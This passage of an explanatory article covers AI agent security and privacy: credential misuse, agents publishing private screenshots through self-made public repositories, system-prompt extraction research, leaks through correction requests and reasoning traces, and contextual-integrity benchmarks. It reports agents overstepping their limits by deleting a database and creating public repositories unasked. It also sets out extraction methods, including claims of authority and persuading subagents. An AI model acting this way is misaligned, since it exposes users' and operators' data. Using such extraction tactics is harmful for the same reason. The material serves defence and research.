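A program can still do a lot of damage in fifteen minutes. In a post summarised by daily.dev, GitGuardian describes an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, using a token that was unrelated to its task and had far too many permissions. A thief can also use a temporary key to make a permanent one. The credentials that Wiz obtained through Amazon Q included session tokens, which expire, but GitGuardian notes that an attacker could have used that access to create new keys. A short-lived key therefore needs narrow permissions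 too. For example, a key that can only read the Lisbon budget is of little use to a thief even before it expires.

Secret scanning searches text for credentials. It is the easiest of the three to add because it requires no changes to the systems that issue the keys. GitGuardian sells a version for Claude Code, Codex and other agents. It scans prompts before they reach the model, and checks file reads, commands and tool calls before they run. If it detects a secret, it blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. It scans tool output only after the tool has run, and alerts the developer if it finds a secret. If a diagnostic message like Dana's contains a key, the alert might come in time to revoke the key but too late to keep it out of the context window.

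Scanners work best on credentials with a distinctive form, such as Google keys, which begin with "AIza". They can miss a password like "lisbon-launch", which looks like ordinary text. Software that replaces secrets with placeholders has the same weakness if it has to recognise each secret by its form, but not if it takes a list of exact values from a vault.

### Misusing a key the agent never sees

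An agent that cannot see a key's value can still use the access the key provides. Suppose EXAMPLE-5512 can authorise payments as well as read budgets. If the caterer's email persuaded the agent to request a payment, the proxy would add the key and forward the request, because the finance system is on its list. GitHub warns that its own proxy for model traffic does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so it should not be relied on to tell the agent from other code running there. In July 2026, in an attack known as GitLost, researchers got one of GitHub's workflows to publish part of a private repository without stealing any key.

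Agents can also misuse access when nobody is attacking them. On 29 September 2026 Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten of the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation of screenshots that programming agents had posted on GitHub. They found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers how things looked before and after a change. As Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but could not attach a picture. A person would drag the image into a browser, but the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

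Gottesman and Kesten reproduced the behaviour with a version of Minesweeper. They asked Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private project and show the result. The model wrote in its reasoning that GitHub would not display images from a private repository in a pull request description and that it had to host them elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a standard procedure within a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

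The cases Glow describes in detail mostly involve customer records and unreleased features, although its summary also mentions secrets. One manufacturer's images showed a utility company's billing records. Glow, which sells security products, gives the number of affected repositories as more than 900 in one place and more than 1,000 in another. The laboratory test supports Glow's explanation of the cause, but one test cannot show how often agents make this choice.

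A credential proxy would not have prevented these leaks, because the agents were using access that the developers had given them and GitHub was an approved destination. Secret scanning would have missed them too, because scanners check text, not images, and in 93% of cases the images were in an employee's personal account, where a company is unlikely to look. A rule about the action would have helped, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent creates a public repository. A proxy can enforce such rules if it examines the whole request and not only its address. Dana's proxy, for example, could allow requests to read a budget but refuse requests to make a payment.

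A proxy must also check replies for keys, because some services quote the original request in their error messages. If the finance system rejected a request and repeated it in full, the reply would include the key the proxy had just added, and the proxy would pass it to the agent. Because the proxy has the exact value, it can search each reply for EXAMPLE-5512 and remove it, which is more reliable than searching for text that resembles a secret. This search could still miss an encoded copy of the key, or a key the proxy has never held. If the agent has permission to create credentials, a successful reply may contain a new one, so the key behind the proxy should not be able to create others.

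## Asking a model for text it was told to withhold

A proxy can keep an API key out of the context window because the model never needs to read the key. But the model does need to read its operator's instructions, and it may also need a customer's record or company figures. Operators who want to keep this text from the user often tell the model in the system prompt not to reveal it.

That sentence removes nothing from the window. It only makes a refusal more likely, and the user can keep changing the request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

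1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance (*p*) of exposing the text, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of exposing it at least once. Real attempts on one model are not independent, and a product can suspend a user who keeps trying. But the operator still needs the model to refuse every time, because one failure exposes the text.

### Extracting system prompts

System prompt extraction means getting a product to disclose its operator's hidden instructions. Some operators regard their prompts as trade secrets. A prompt may also list the conditions under which the model makes exceptions, and an attacker who knows those conditions can pretend to meet them.

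By 2024 researchers had automated these requests. The program PLeak refined its requests on one model before using them on another, while Raccoon worked through a catalogue of handwritten ones. OWASP added system prompt leakage to its 2025 list of risks after incidents showed that developers could not rely on prompts staying secret, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

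In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a programming agent try to extract models' private prompts, choosing among 28 techniques and tracking what worked on each target. Some techniques change the form of the request, such as its language or layout, because a model may not have learned to refuse requests in that form. Others apply social pressure, such as a claim of authority, so that the model's training to be helpful works against its instruction to keep the prompt private. The researchers got the idea from Claude Code, which disclosed 6,973 tokens of its own instructions when they simply asked. Its subagents, the helpers it starts for particular tasks, refused at first but complied when the researchers had Claude Code try to persuade them.

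The agent then questioned 41 commercial models. Zheng and colleagues report success on all of them, 33 after a single request and eight only after a longer conversation. However, they did not know most of the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if a model's repeated answers agreed with one another. Consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. The researchers also rate 68% of the extracted prompts as weak, meaning they contain little beyond a basic identity and general principles such as avoiding harm. A model could produce such text from its training, without reading a hidden prompt.

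Their tests with known prompts are better evidence. They gave a prompt to four leading models of the time and compared the embeddings of the prompt and the extracted text, with a score of 1 meaning that the embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, a reduction of 6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction raised the score slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer instruction, which described the known techniques and how to respond to them, lowered the average to 0.587. These scores do not measure how much of the prompt leaked, and a sensible guess at a typical prompt would also score above zero. The comparison between defences is more informative and suggests that the plain instruction did very little to protect the prompt.

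### Refusing to quote but agreeing to correct

A model that refuses to quote a passage may still summarise it, translate it or use it in a calculation. Models learn from examples when to refuse, and a request that names the secret is easy to recognise. A request for a summary looks like ordinary work, and a good summary includes the important facts. To follow the operator's rule, the model has to identify which of those facts is protected.

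Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested two ways of asking for withheld data on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each system prompt set up a service such as a hospital portal and contained the records of three invented people, one of them the user. It also included a rule against giving the user anyone else's data, "not even partially, translated, summarised or in another format". The user either asked directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis, or supplied a wrong value and asked the model to check it. A stricter version of the rule also prohibited confirming, correcting or completing such details.

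The table gives the percentage of replies in which the larger model from each family disclosed the protected record.

| Model | Direct request | Request for a correction | Correction, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 27% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

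An operator who tried only the direct request would have judged all six models fairly safe. In one reply, the smaller Apertus model declined to confirm or correct the number, then gave the correct number in the next sentence. Even under the stricter rule, which described the trick exactly, Apertus 70B disclosed the record in 88% of replies.

Gemma 4 31B resisted every request for a correction, but when Otroshi Shahreza asked it whether another person was born before the user, it answered correctly in 96% of cases. Questions that required a calculation also drew out withheld information. To separate disclosure from lucky guesses, Otroshi Shahreza asked each question about two versions of a record that differed in one detail. Apertus 8B answered correctly for both versions in 26% of pairs, and in 91% when it could reason before answering. An answer such as "12 years" can reveal information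 without copying any text from the record, and a refusal can reveal a diagnosis if the model refuses more often for some diagnoses than for others.

These are fairly small open models with no access controls, so the rates do not apply to commercial products. The difference in rates between models matters more, because it means the same confidentiality rule can work on one model and fail on another.

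### Protected facts in long documents

In *Doc-PP*, Jang, Chang and Lee (2026) tested larger models on real documents. They took 90 long PDFs, mostly business, financial and research reports, and picked out facts a company might want to withhold. They turned each fact into a policy beginning "Do not disclose". In 443 direct questions, the user asks for the fact by the name used in the policy. In 698 indirect questions, the user asks for a summary that would be incomplete without the fact.

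In one example, the policy protects the minimum frequency of a company's penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into its own systems. The user asks for a summary of how the company checks its security, including the "cadence" of the checks. The model should describe the tests and leave out how often they happen. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer contained the protected value. The leakage rate is the percentage of answers that did. The table shows the results when models received the pages as images.

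| Model | Leakage, direct questions | Leakage, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 11.5% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large | 45.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 75.6% | 93.5% |

All six models leaked more on the indirect questions. Jang and colleagues wrote those questions so that nobody could answer them fully without stating the protected value. A question about "cadence" is a request for the protected frequency under another name, so the test partly measures whether the model recognises it. A summary request that did not ask about the protected value would probably leak it less often.

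A model can also reveal a secret by calculating it from other numbers. In another case, the policy protects a company's revenue from the Middle East. GPT-5.2 calculated it by multiplying the region's percentage from a pie chart by the total revenue given in the text. Neither number is itself the secret, so a model checking each one against the policy could reasonably permit both. Gemini 3 Flash leaked protected information on 72.8% of indirect questions that depended on one passage of text and 84.6% of those that depended on several.

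Jang and colleagues also report that models often leaked more when they received extracted text instead of page images, possibly because text makes figures easier to use. Their results for the three reasoning models do not show this clearly. With text, leak rates on indirect questions rose by half a percentage point or less for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL Thinking, and fell from 46.8% to 37.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

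Adding pages around a secret did little to protect it when Jang and colleagues varied the number of pages on each side of the relevant one from two to 25. Leakage was 64.2% with two pages and 62.3% with 25, and it stayed between 60% and 70% at every length in between, with no steady trend. They conclude that the leaks come from reasoning over a few relevant pages. The model can use the user's question to find the passages that match and give very little weight to the rest. Extra pages could protect the secret only by making its page hard to find, and then the model would also struggle to answer permitted questions about that page. But the models' coverage of permitted points fell only slightly, from 70.7% to 66.8%.

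Fifty-one pages fill only a small part of a million-token window, so the test cannot show what happens at full length. But GPT-6 Astra scores high at finding items in very long texts, which gives little reason to expect withheld text to be safe at that length.

### Reasoning as a second output

A model that reasons before answering may follow the operator's rule in its final answer but not in its reasoning. For example, it can state a patient's diagnosis while reasoning and then decline to give it in the answer. Some products display the reasoning, and logs may store it even when the user sees only the answer.

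In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented person's profile and asked them to decide whether to share one detail, such as the person's age, for a task like booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real detail.

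Green and colleagues examined 100 of these leaks and attributed about three-quarters to simple recall. For example, the model wrote down an age before deciding whether to share it. A model asked about a value tends to copy it into its reasoning text, which it uses as scratch paper.

On average, 5.55% of final answers included some of the model's reasoning, because the model resumed reasoning after it should have finished. The researchers could also extract the reasoning deliberately, and in 24.7% of cases this gave them at least one detail that they had not obtained by extracting the prompt. Forcing three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 made their answers reveal less personal information, but it also raised the share of reasoning texts with personal details by 12 percentage points, an increase that an operator who checked only the answers would have missed.

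Newer models also expose data they were told to withhold. Otroshi Shahreza found protected data in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Reasoning reduced Qwen3 8B's leak rate in final answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed a record in the reasoning, the answer, or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

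Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that instructions substantially reduced personal data in the reasoning of the most capable models, while weaker models needed further training on examples of discreet reasoning. The difference in capability may explain the conflicting results, since the two studies in which instructions failed used only open models. When Green and colleagues replaced personal data in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, the answers withheld inappropriate details about 3 percentage points more often but shared appropriate ones about 8 points less often.

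### Training models to put the operator first

Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over text from tools. They give it examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. When a user tells the model to ignore the operator's instructions, that is the kind of conflict it was trained to resolve in the operator's favour.

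Such training should work best against open challenges of this kind. It helps less when a request doesn't openly conflict with the model's instructions. A user who asks for a correction or a summary isn't telling the model to disobey anyone, so the model can apply the priorities correctly and still fail to detect that its answer contains the secret.

The Apertus developers published their models at several stages of training, which let Otroshi Shahreza compare them. One stage rewarded verifiably correct answers and included no safety examples. After it, the 70B model's disclosure rate on requests for a correction rose from 84% to 96%. Replacing a wrong value with the right one is close to what that stage rewarded. After a later stage trained the model on preferred answers, disclosure on direct requests fell from 32% to 4%, but disclosure on requests for a correction stayed at about 96%. These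 results show that a model can get better at refusing an obvious request while getting worse at resisting a less obvious one, though they don't directly test training on priorities.

Ranking instructions by their source also does not establish who the user is. In another test, the rule let registered representatives receive a person's data. Qwen3 8B, when reasoning, disclosed the record in 91% of cases in which the user claimed to be a representative while logged in as someone else. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified the mismatch but made an excuse for it. The Gemma 4 models and Olmo 3.1 32B disclosed the record in at most 6% of such cases and still served most genuine representatives. Models can therefore learn to make this check, but an ordinary program that compares the login with a list of representatives would make it every time.

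### Filters on requests and answers

An operator can filter out suspicious requests before they reach the model. The classifier in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) scores each request from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be an extraction attempt. It catches familiar attempts that arrive in a single message, but has more trouble with an attacker who adapts over several messages, each of which may look harmless when scored separately.

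Other filters inspect the model's answer. The simplest searches for an exact copy of the protected text. This works well for an API key or a paragraph copied from the system prompt, but it misses translations, paraphrases and copies with a space between every letter. Zheng and colleagues classified only 2% of their extracted prompts as verbatim, so an exact search would have missed nearly all the others.

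A filter can instead look for similar text by counting shared phrases or comparing embeddings. This catches close paraphrases, and multilingual embeddings can catch translations. The operator has to choose how much similarity to allow. If a shop's system prompt contains its refund policy, a strict filter will block a correct explanation of refunds because it resembles the prompt. A loose filter will let through a vaguer description of the secret. Neither filter is much use against short answers such as "yes" or "12 years", which resemble nothing in the protected record.

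A second model can judge meaning, as ARBITER does for access to documents. Jang and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, a model received its own draft and the policy and revised the draft. The second separates the work into steps:

1. The model breaks its intended answer into individual facts.
2. It checks each fact against the policy and discards any that would violate it.
3. It writes the answer from the facts that remain.

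For Gemini 3 Flash, 64.6% of answers to indirect questions leaked without a defence, compared with 38.8% with revision and 30.5% with checks on individual facts. A short statement is easier to judge than a long paragraph that contains the secret. But checking facts reduced coverage of permitted points from 69.0% to 55.8%, while revision reduced it only to 66.9%. Checking facts also made the model write more than twice as many tokens as it did without a defence.

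If anyone can read the model's reasoning, the filter has to cover the reasoning too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares fixed rules, a word-frequency classifier, a program that recognises names and other personal details, and language models acting as judges. None was best in every case. A judge using Claude Opus found the most leaks, while the recognition program protected best when the researchers weighted riskier kinds of data more heavily. Both missed leaks in the reasoning of some models, including DeepSeek-R1. The study counted only details that reappeared in their original form, so it did not test for paraphrased leaks.

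### OWASP's advice on hidden instructions

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords, connection strings and descriptions of who has which permissions belong in systems that the model cannot read directly. Users can often work out an assistant's restrictions from how it behaves, without seeing the prompt's exact wording.

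A new edition replaced that list in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as drawing on thousands of real incidents. It renames the category "hidden context exposure" and moves it from seventh to eighth. The renamed category covers everything an operator supplies but does not intend users to see, including tool descriptions and, according to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, policy text that the product retrieves. Tool descriptions give an attacker the names and settings of the actions the model can take.

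The advice has changed little. SC Media reports that developers should assume users can discover hidden context, keep credentials out of it, and never rely on it alone to decide what someone may do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new edition also tells developers to assume that someone will eventually use prompt injection to get past the model's instructions.

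OWASP's example from 2025 is a bank chatbot whose system prompt says that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who extracts the prompt learns a rule that the bank could have made public. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer may be able to talk the chatbot into a larger transfer, even without seeing the prompt.

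## Private details disclosed to others during ordinary tasks

An assistant can also disclose private information that nobody asked for. For example, Dana's assistant might decline a late meeting with the caterer and give Dana's epilepsy as the reason. The reason is true and makes the refusal sound more polite, but the caterer doesn't need to know it.

Nothing in Dana's request would trigger a filter, and access controls would let the assistant read the memory note because it is about her. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes point out that much of the earlier research on leaks from agents studied attacks. Harmless requests can cause leaks too.

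### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Dana's neurologist needs to know about her epilepsy, so labelling the note "confidential" would not solve the problem. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. Under this theory, a transfer of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Five parameters are used to assess this: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of transfer, such as a duty of confidentiality.

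Suppose Dana had a seizure last week and asks an assistant to write two emails.

| Parameter | Email to her neurologist | Email to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana, through her assistant | Dana, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The neurologist | The manager |
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Type of information | Date of her last seizure | Date of her last seizure |
| Conditions of transfer | In confidence, for her treatment | None agreed; the email is about moving a meeting |
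| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

Both emails contain the same health detail, so a rule based on that detail alone would get one of them wrong. Telling Dana's employer could also be proper under different conditions. For example, if she asked the personnel department for shorter hours, it might need medical evidence and promise to keep it private. If the seizure had been her brother's, her permission alone would not be enough to share it.

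### From ConfAIde to CIMemories

ConfAIde (2023) was an early test of whether models follow such norms. One of its creators explains in the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* that it had four tiers with different amounts of context, including scenes in which several people know different things. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time.

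PrivacyLens (2024) moved from asking models questions about privacy to testing agents that use tools. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivacyLens as showing that a model can correctly identify a privacy norm and still break it when it acts. For example, a model may correctly answer that a manager should not learn about a seizure, then mention the seizure in an email.

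Earlier tests typically used simple scenes with a single secret. A real assistant accumulates many memories, and each may be appropriate to share with some recipients but not others. To test this, Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, such as a salary, a drug dose or a divorce case number. They also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as asking a bank's loan officer for a loan. About 46 tasks per person were usable. The researchers put all of a person's memories in the prompt, in the format OpenAI used in September 2025, and asked the model for a complete message to the recipient. Each model wrote five messages per task.

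Labelling the details by hand would have taken up to 189 × 49 = 9,261 judgements per person, so the researchers used GPT-5 to label which details each task required and which the person would not want to share. GPT-5 did this in the roles of three characters from a well-known series of privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations, one who weighs drawbacks against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. It labelled each detail ten times in each role, and a detail counts in the test only if all the labels agree. An average task has about 7 necessary details and 84 inappropriate ones.

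Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the details that each message stated in full. The test reports two measures:

- The violation rate covers every detail that is inappropriate for at least one task. It is the percentage of those details that the model disclosed in at least one message where they were inappropriate.
- Completeness is the average percentage of necessary details that a message included.

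A model that wrote nothing would score 0% on both, and one that copied out every memory would score 100% on both. The table shows the results from Mireshghallah and colleagues.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
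| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's violation rate of 25.1% is the share of details it disclosed at least once where they were inappropriate, not the share of its messages that leaked something. On average, a detail is inappropriate for about 26 tasks, and with five messages per task, the model has about 130 chances to disclose it. If those chances were independent and equally likely to cause a leak, a leak rate of 0.2% per chance would produce GPT-5's score. At that rate, about one message in six would still contain at least one inappropriate detail, because each prompt includes so many of them.

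Leaks also accumulate with use. With one message per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five messages per task, it reached 25.1%, because the model disclosed different details in response to identical prompts. A user who finds no leak in one email therefore learns little about the next.

Models often identified the relevant subject but failed to separate the necessary details from the unnecessary ones. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial details and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other leaks had little to do with the task. One loan application mentioned the applicant's weight loss, and one message to an emergency room listed a withheld bonus of $3,500.

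Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models trade completeness for fewer violations. The table supports this only loosely, because although GPT-4o disclosed the least and omitted the most, GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures. Their experiment with GPT-5's instructions is stronger evidence. Prompts to prioritize privacy lowered both violations and completeness, and a prompt to prioritize finishing the task raised both. Reasoning helped more, since a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering had fewer violations and almost the same completeness.

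The people in CIMemories are invented, and the models write single messages without using tools. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends the test to conversations between agents. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use CIMemories for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only alongside others and many labels in the published data are blank. Some of the blank labels may belong to ambiguous details that CIMemories deliberately leaves unscored.

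### Results on newer models

Newer models still make these mistakes. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), Goel and Gurevych tested 15 computer-using agents with access to personal applications. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the agents that performed best at their tasks were among those that leaked the most. *CI-Work*, which simulates office work, also found that agents with higher task scores often committed more violations. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and unlike in the Qwen3 result, more reasoning did not solve the problem.

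*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents protect credit card numbers and other explicit identifiers far better than they protect personal preferences and similar details. Identifiers look sensitive wherever they appear, but a model must consider who will read a preference to recognise it as private. Repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models improperly disclosed data in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to cause mistakes. The rate of such disclosure, which OpenAI labels "data exfiltration", was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Adding the rules that tell deployed agents when to ask for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%.

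OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents based on GPT-6 Astra, on a series of related tasks in which the agents had to work out when the limits of their authority changed. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI observed no severe breaches. These figures also cover other mistakes, such as unwanted edits to shared documents, so they are not comparable with CIMemories scores. Researchers at Meta built CIMemories, but the safety scorecards in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) include no test of contextual integrity.

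### When a form requires something the user left out

A user can try to prevent such leaks by giving an agent only a short summary of what it needs. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when the summary lacks something a website requires.

For example, a customer returning a purchase tells an agent the item, the date and the reason, but the shop's form also requires an order number. The agent can find it in the customer's account, where it may also open saved addresses, billing details and old support messages. Everything it opens stays in its context window. The form's optional fields then encourage the agent to share more. The researchers' travel form, for instance, includes the text "an invoice or card note can help".

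Cheong and colleagues do not count this as prompt injection, because the text on the form never directs the agent away from its task. The distinction is small, since the agent still treats a stranger's suggestion as a reason to disclose data.

The test websites covered job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical intake, and used invented data. Each site had an ordinary version and a manipulated one with wording that encouraged extra disclosure. Six main models ran in up to three agent programs, ten times in each combination. A run succeeded if every required field was correct. Disclosure counted as unauthorised if the agent submitted sensitive information beyond what the task strictly required, or details about other people.

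The table gives average results for the five conditions, with the ordinary websites in the first row and the manipulated ones in the rest. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Condition | What the agent received | Tasks completed | Completed without unauthorised disclosure | Completed tasks that included a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | All the ordinary files, with no summary | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
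| Summary complete | A summary with every required detail | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Summary incomplete | The same summary with one required detail missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| Soft boundary | The incomplete summary and advice to avoid other sensitive files | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Access restriction | The incomplete summary and strict rules on what to open and submit | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

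Leaving one detail out of the summary reduced the number of completed tasks and made disclosure more common in those that were completed. Cheong and colleagues give the completion rate for the incomplete summary as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another. Their headline figure of about 37% is the average of two scores for how much sensitive material agents submitted in completed tasks, not a share of runs.

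The effect varied with the missing detail. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find the missing detail for a product return, its disclosure score rose from 0% to 58.1%. In the job application, the missing detail was an email address. Haiku and both Gemini 2.5 models made one up in every run, so they failed the task without disclosing anything. In the travel booking, several agents disclosed more when the summary was complete, because they followed the site's suggestions instead of leaving optional fields blank as they had when a detail was missing.

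### Written rules and an enforced check

The access restriction was only a document telling the agent which files to use, and the agent could still open the others. In the medical task, the rules stopped all unauthorised disclosure, but agents still opened sensitive records, which then stayed in the context window. In the travel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and completed nothing.

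Cheong and colleagues also tested a check outside the agent. Before a form reaches the website, a separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary, and software clears any optional field whose content the summary does not support. In a test with three models, the check lowered the average disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for details about other people from 43.9% to 1.4%. Completion stayed at 65% because the check never changes required fields.

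That exemption is also the main weakness. GPT-5.4 filled a required field about professional experience with an employer's name and a job title that were not in the summary, and the check allowed it. The website's owner decides which fields are required, so a dishonest owner could presumably bypass the check by requiring the sensitive ones. Asking the user to approve the finished form would also come late, because by then the agent has read the sensitive files and the form looks complete.

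The study did not test a technical block on the files. A block would keep the other records out of the context window, but the agent would still lack the order number and would need to ask the user for it.

### Giving the agent only the details it needs

Withholding a private detail from the model is the surest way to keep it out of an email the model writes. AirGapAgent, a 2024 system, does this with two models. One selects the user data needed for the task, and the other carries out the task using only that data.

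CIMemories provides direct evidence for filtering out details that a task doesn't need. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the necessary details the same and gradually added inappropriate ones, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while the completeness of its messages stayed level. A perfect filter for an average task would pass on about 7 of the 147 details. GapLeak also supports filtering. Agents given a complete summary and an ordinary website finished 83.3% of tasks and made no unauthorised disclosures.

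But someone has to choose the details in advance. If a model chooses them, it can make the same mistakes as a model writing the email, and a form may require a detail that nobody expected. Software could instead attach a list of permitted readers to each memory and check that list before sending an email.

A weaker version leaves the data accessible but tells the agent to use only what it needs. Goel and Gurevych tested three such prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to UKP Lab's project page, one told the agent to read only the fields the task required. Another gave it a checklist that included whether each item was necessary and appropriate for the recipient, and the third told it to name the recipient and the applicable norms. Leakage fell by 33 to 36 percentage points, and task scores rose by 16 to 23.

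These prompts avoided the trade-off seen in CIMemories, possibly because of their wording. The strictest CIMemories prompt instructed GPT-5 to omit anything it possibly could, even if it might be helpful, which could lead the model to leave out necessary details. A checklist gives the model a way to distinguish necessary details from those it should omit. Even after a 36-point reduction, an agent that began with leaks in more than half of its scenarios would still leak in many of them.

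### Training models to judge what is appropriate

Developers can also train a model to make these judgements. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest a reward that penalises inappropriate disclosure, and in 2025 Lan and colleagues trained models for contextual integrity using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The reward would also have to credit the model for including necessary details, or the model could score well by writing almost nothing.

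OpenAI's results suggest that training can reduce improper disclosure. The company trained GPT-6 Astra to take care with actions that have serious consequences, and Astra's rate of improper disclosure was less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from that training.

Training for another purpose can undo the benefit. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness made models worse at separating necessary memories from inappropriate ones in CIMemories. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A model rewarded in training for using everything it knows about a person can learn to do so whoever the recipient is. An operator that adapts a model to its own business should therefore test again what the model discloses.

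A system can also prompt an agent to make this judgement as it works. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) adds a planning stage in which the model assesses who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This reduced privacy failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, but it also lowered task performance by an amount that varied between models.

All these methods depend on the model recognising that it is about to disclose something. Shim and colleagues defeated a carefully written set of consent rules by inviting an agent to add its notes to a shared page. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork and wrote down a person's health details without checking for consent. This and two other new attacks leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items, compared with at most 3% for the attacks the rules were designed to stop.

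### Disagreement about norms and the limits of model judges

People disagree about which private details are appropriate to share. One person with epilepsy may tell every colleague so that they know what to do during a seizure, while another may tell nobody. CIMemories avoids these disagreements by scoring only the details on which its three characters agree. This excludes about 56 of the 147 details (38%) for an average task, but a real assistant still has to decide whether to share them.

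GPT-5 also played all three characters. Mireshghallah and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models' judgements about what is private mostly match people's or are more cautious. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so labels based on its own judgements may have favoured it. Models also made errors on Thornton and colleagues' court cases, which is another reason to doubt the labels.

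Judges can more easily check whether a message contains a particular detail, but they can still miss disclosures. CIMemories used DeepSeek-R1 as its judge and told it to ignore any detail that a message only implied or stated in part. An email that mentioned "medication for seizures" might therefore not count as disclosing epilepsy. A reader can also sometimes infer a memory from an answer that never mentions it, so the violation rates in CIMemories probably understate what a recipient could learn.

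GapLeak detects disclosures with fixed rules that search for known sensitive terms. Cheong and colleagues compared the results with human judgements of 200 runs and found correlations of 0.94 for the user's own data and 0.98 for other people's. This shows that the rules reliably find the information in a form, but not that sending it was wrong. The study treats every optional field as unauthorised, so it counted the family contacts included in nearly all completed forms on the ordinary medical website as disclosures. Many patients would want their clinic to have an emergency contact, and sharing one could be entirely proper under contextual integrity.

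## Hidden instructions that send context data to an attacker

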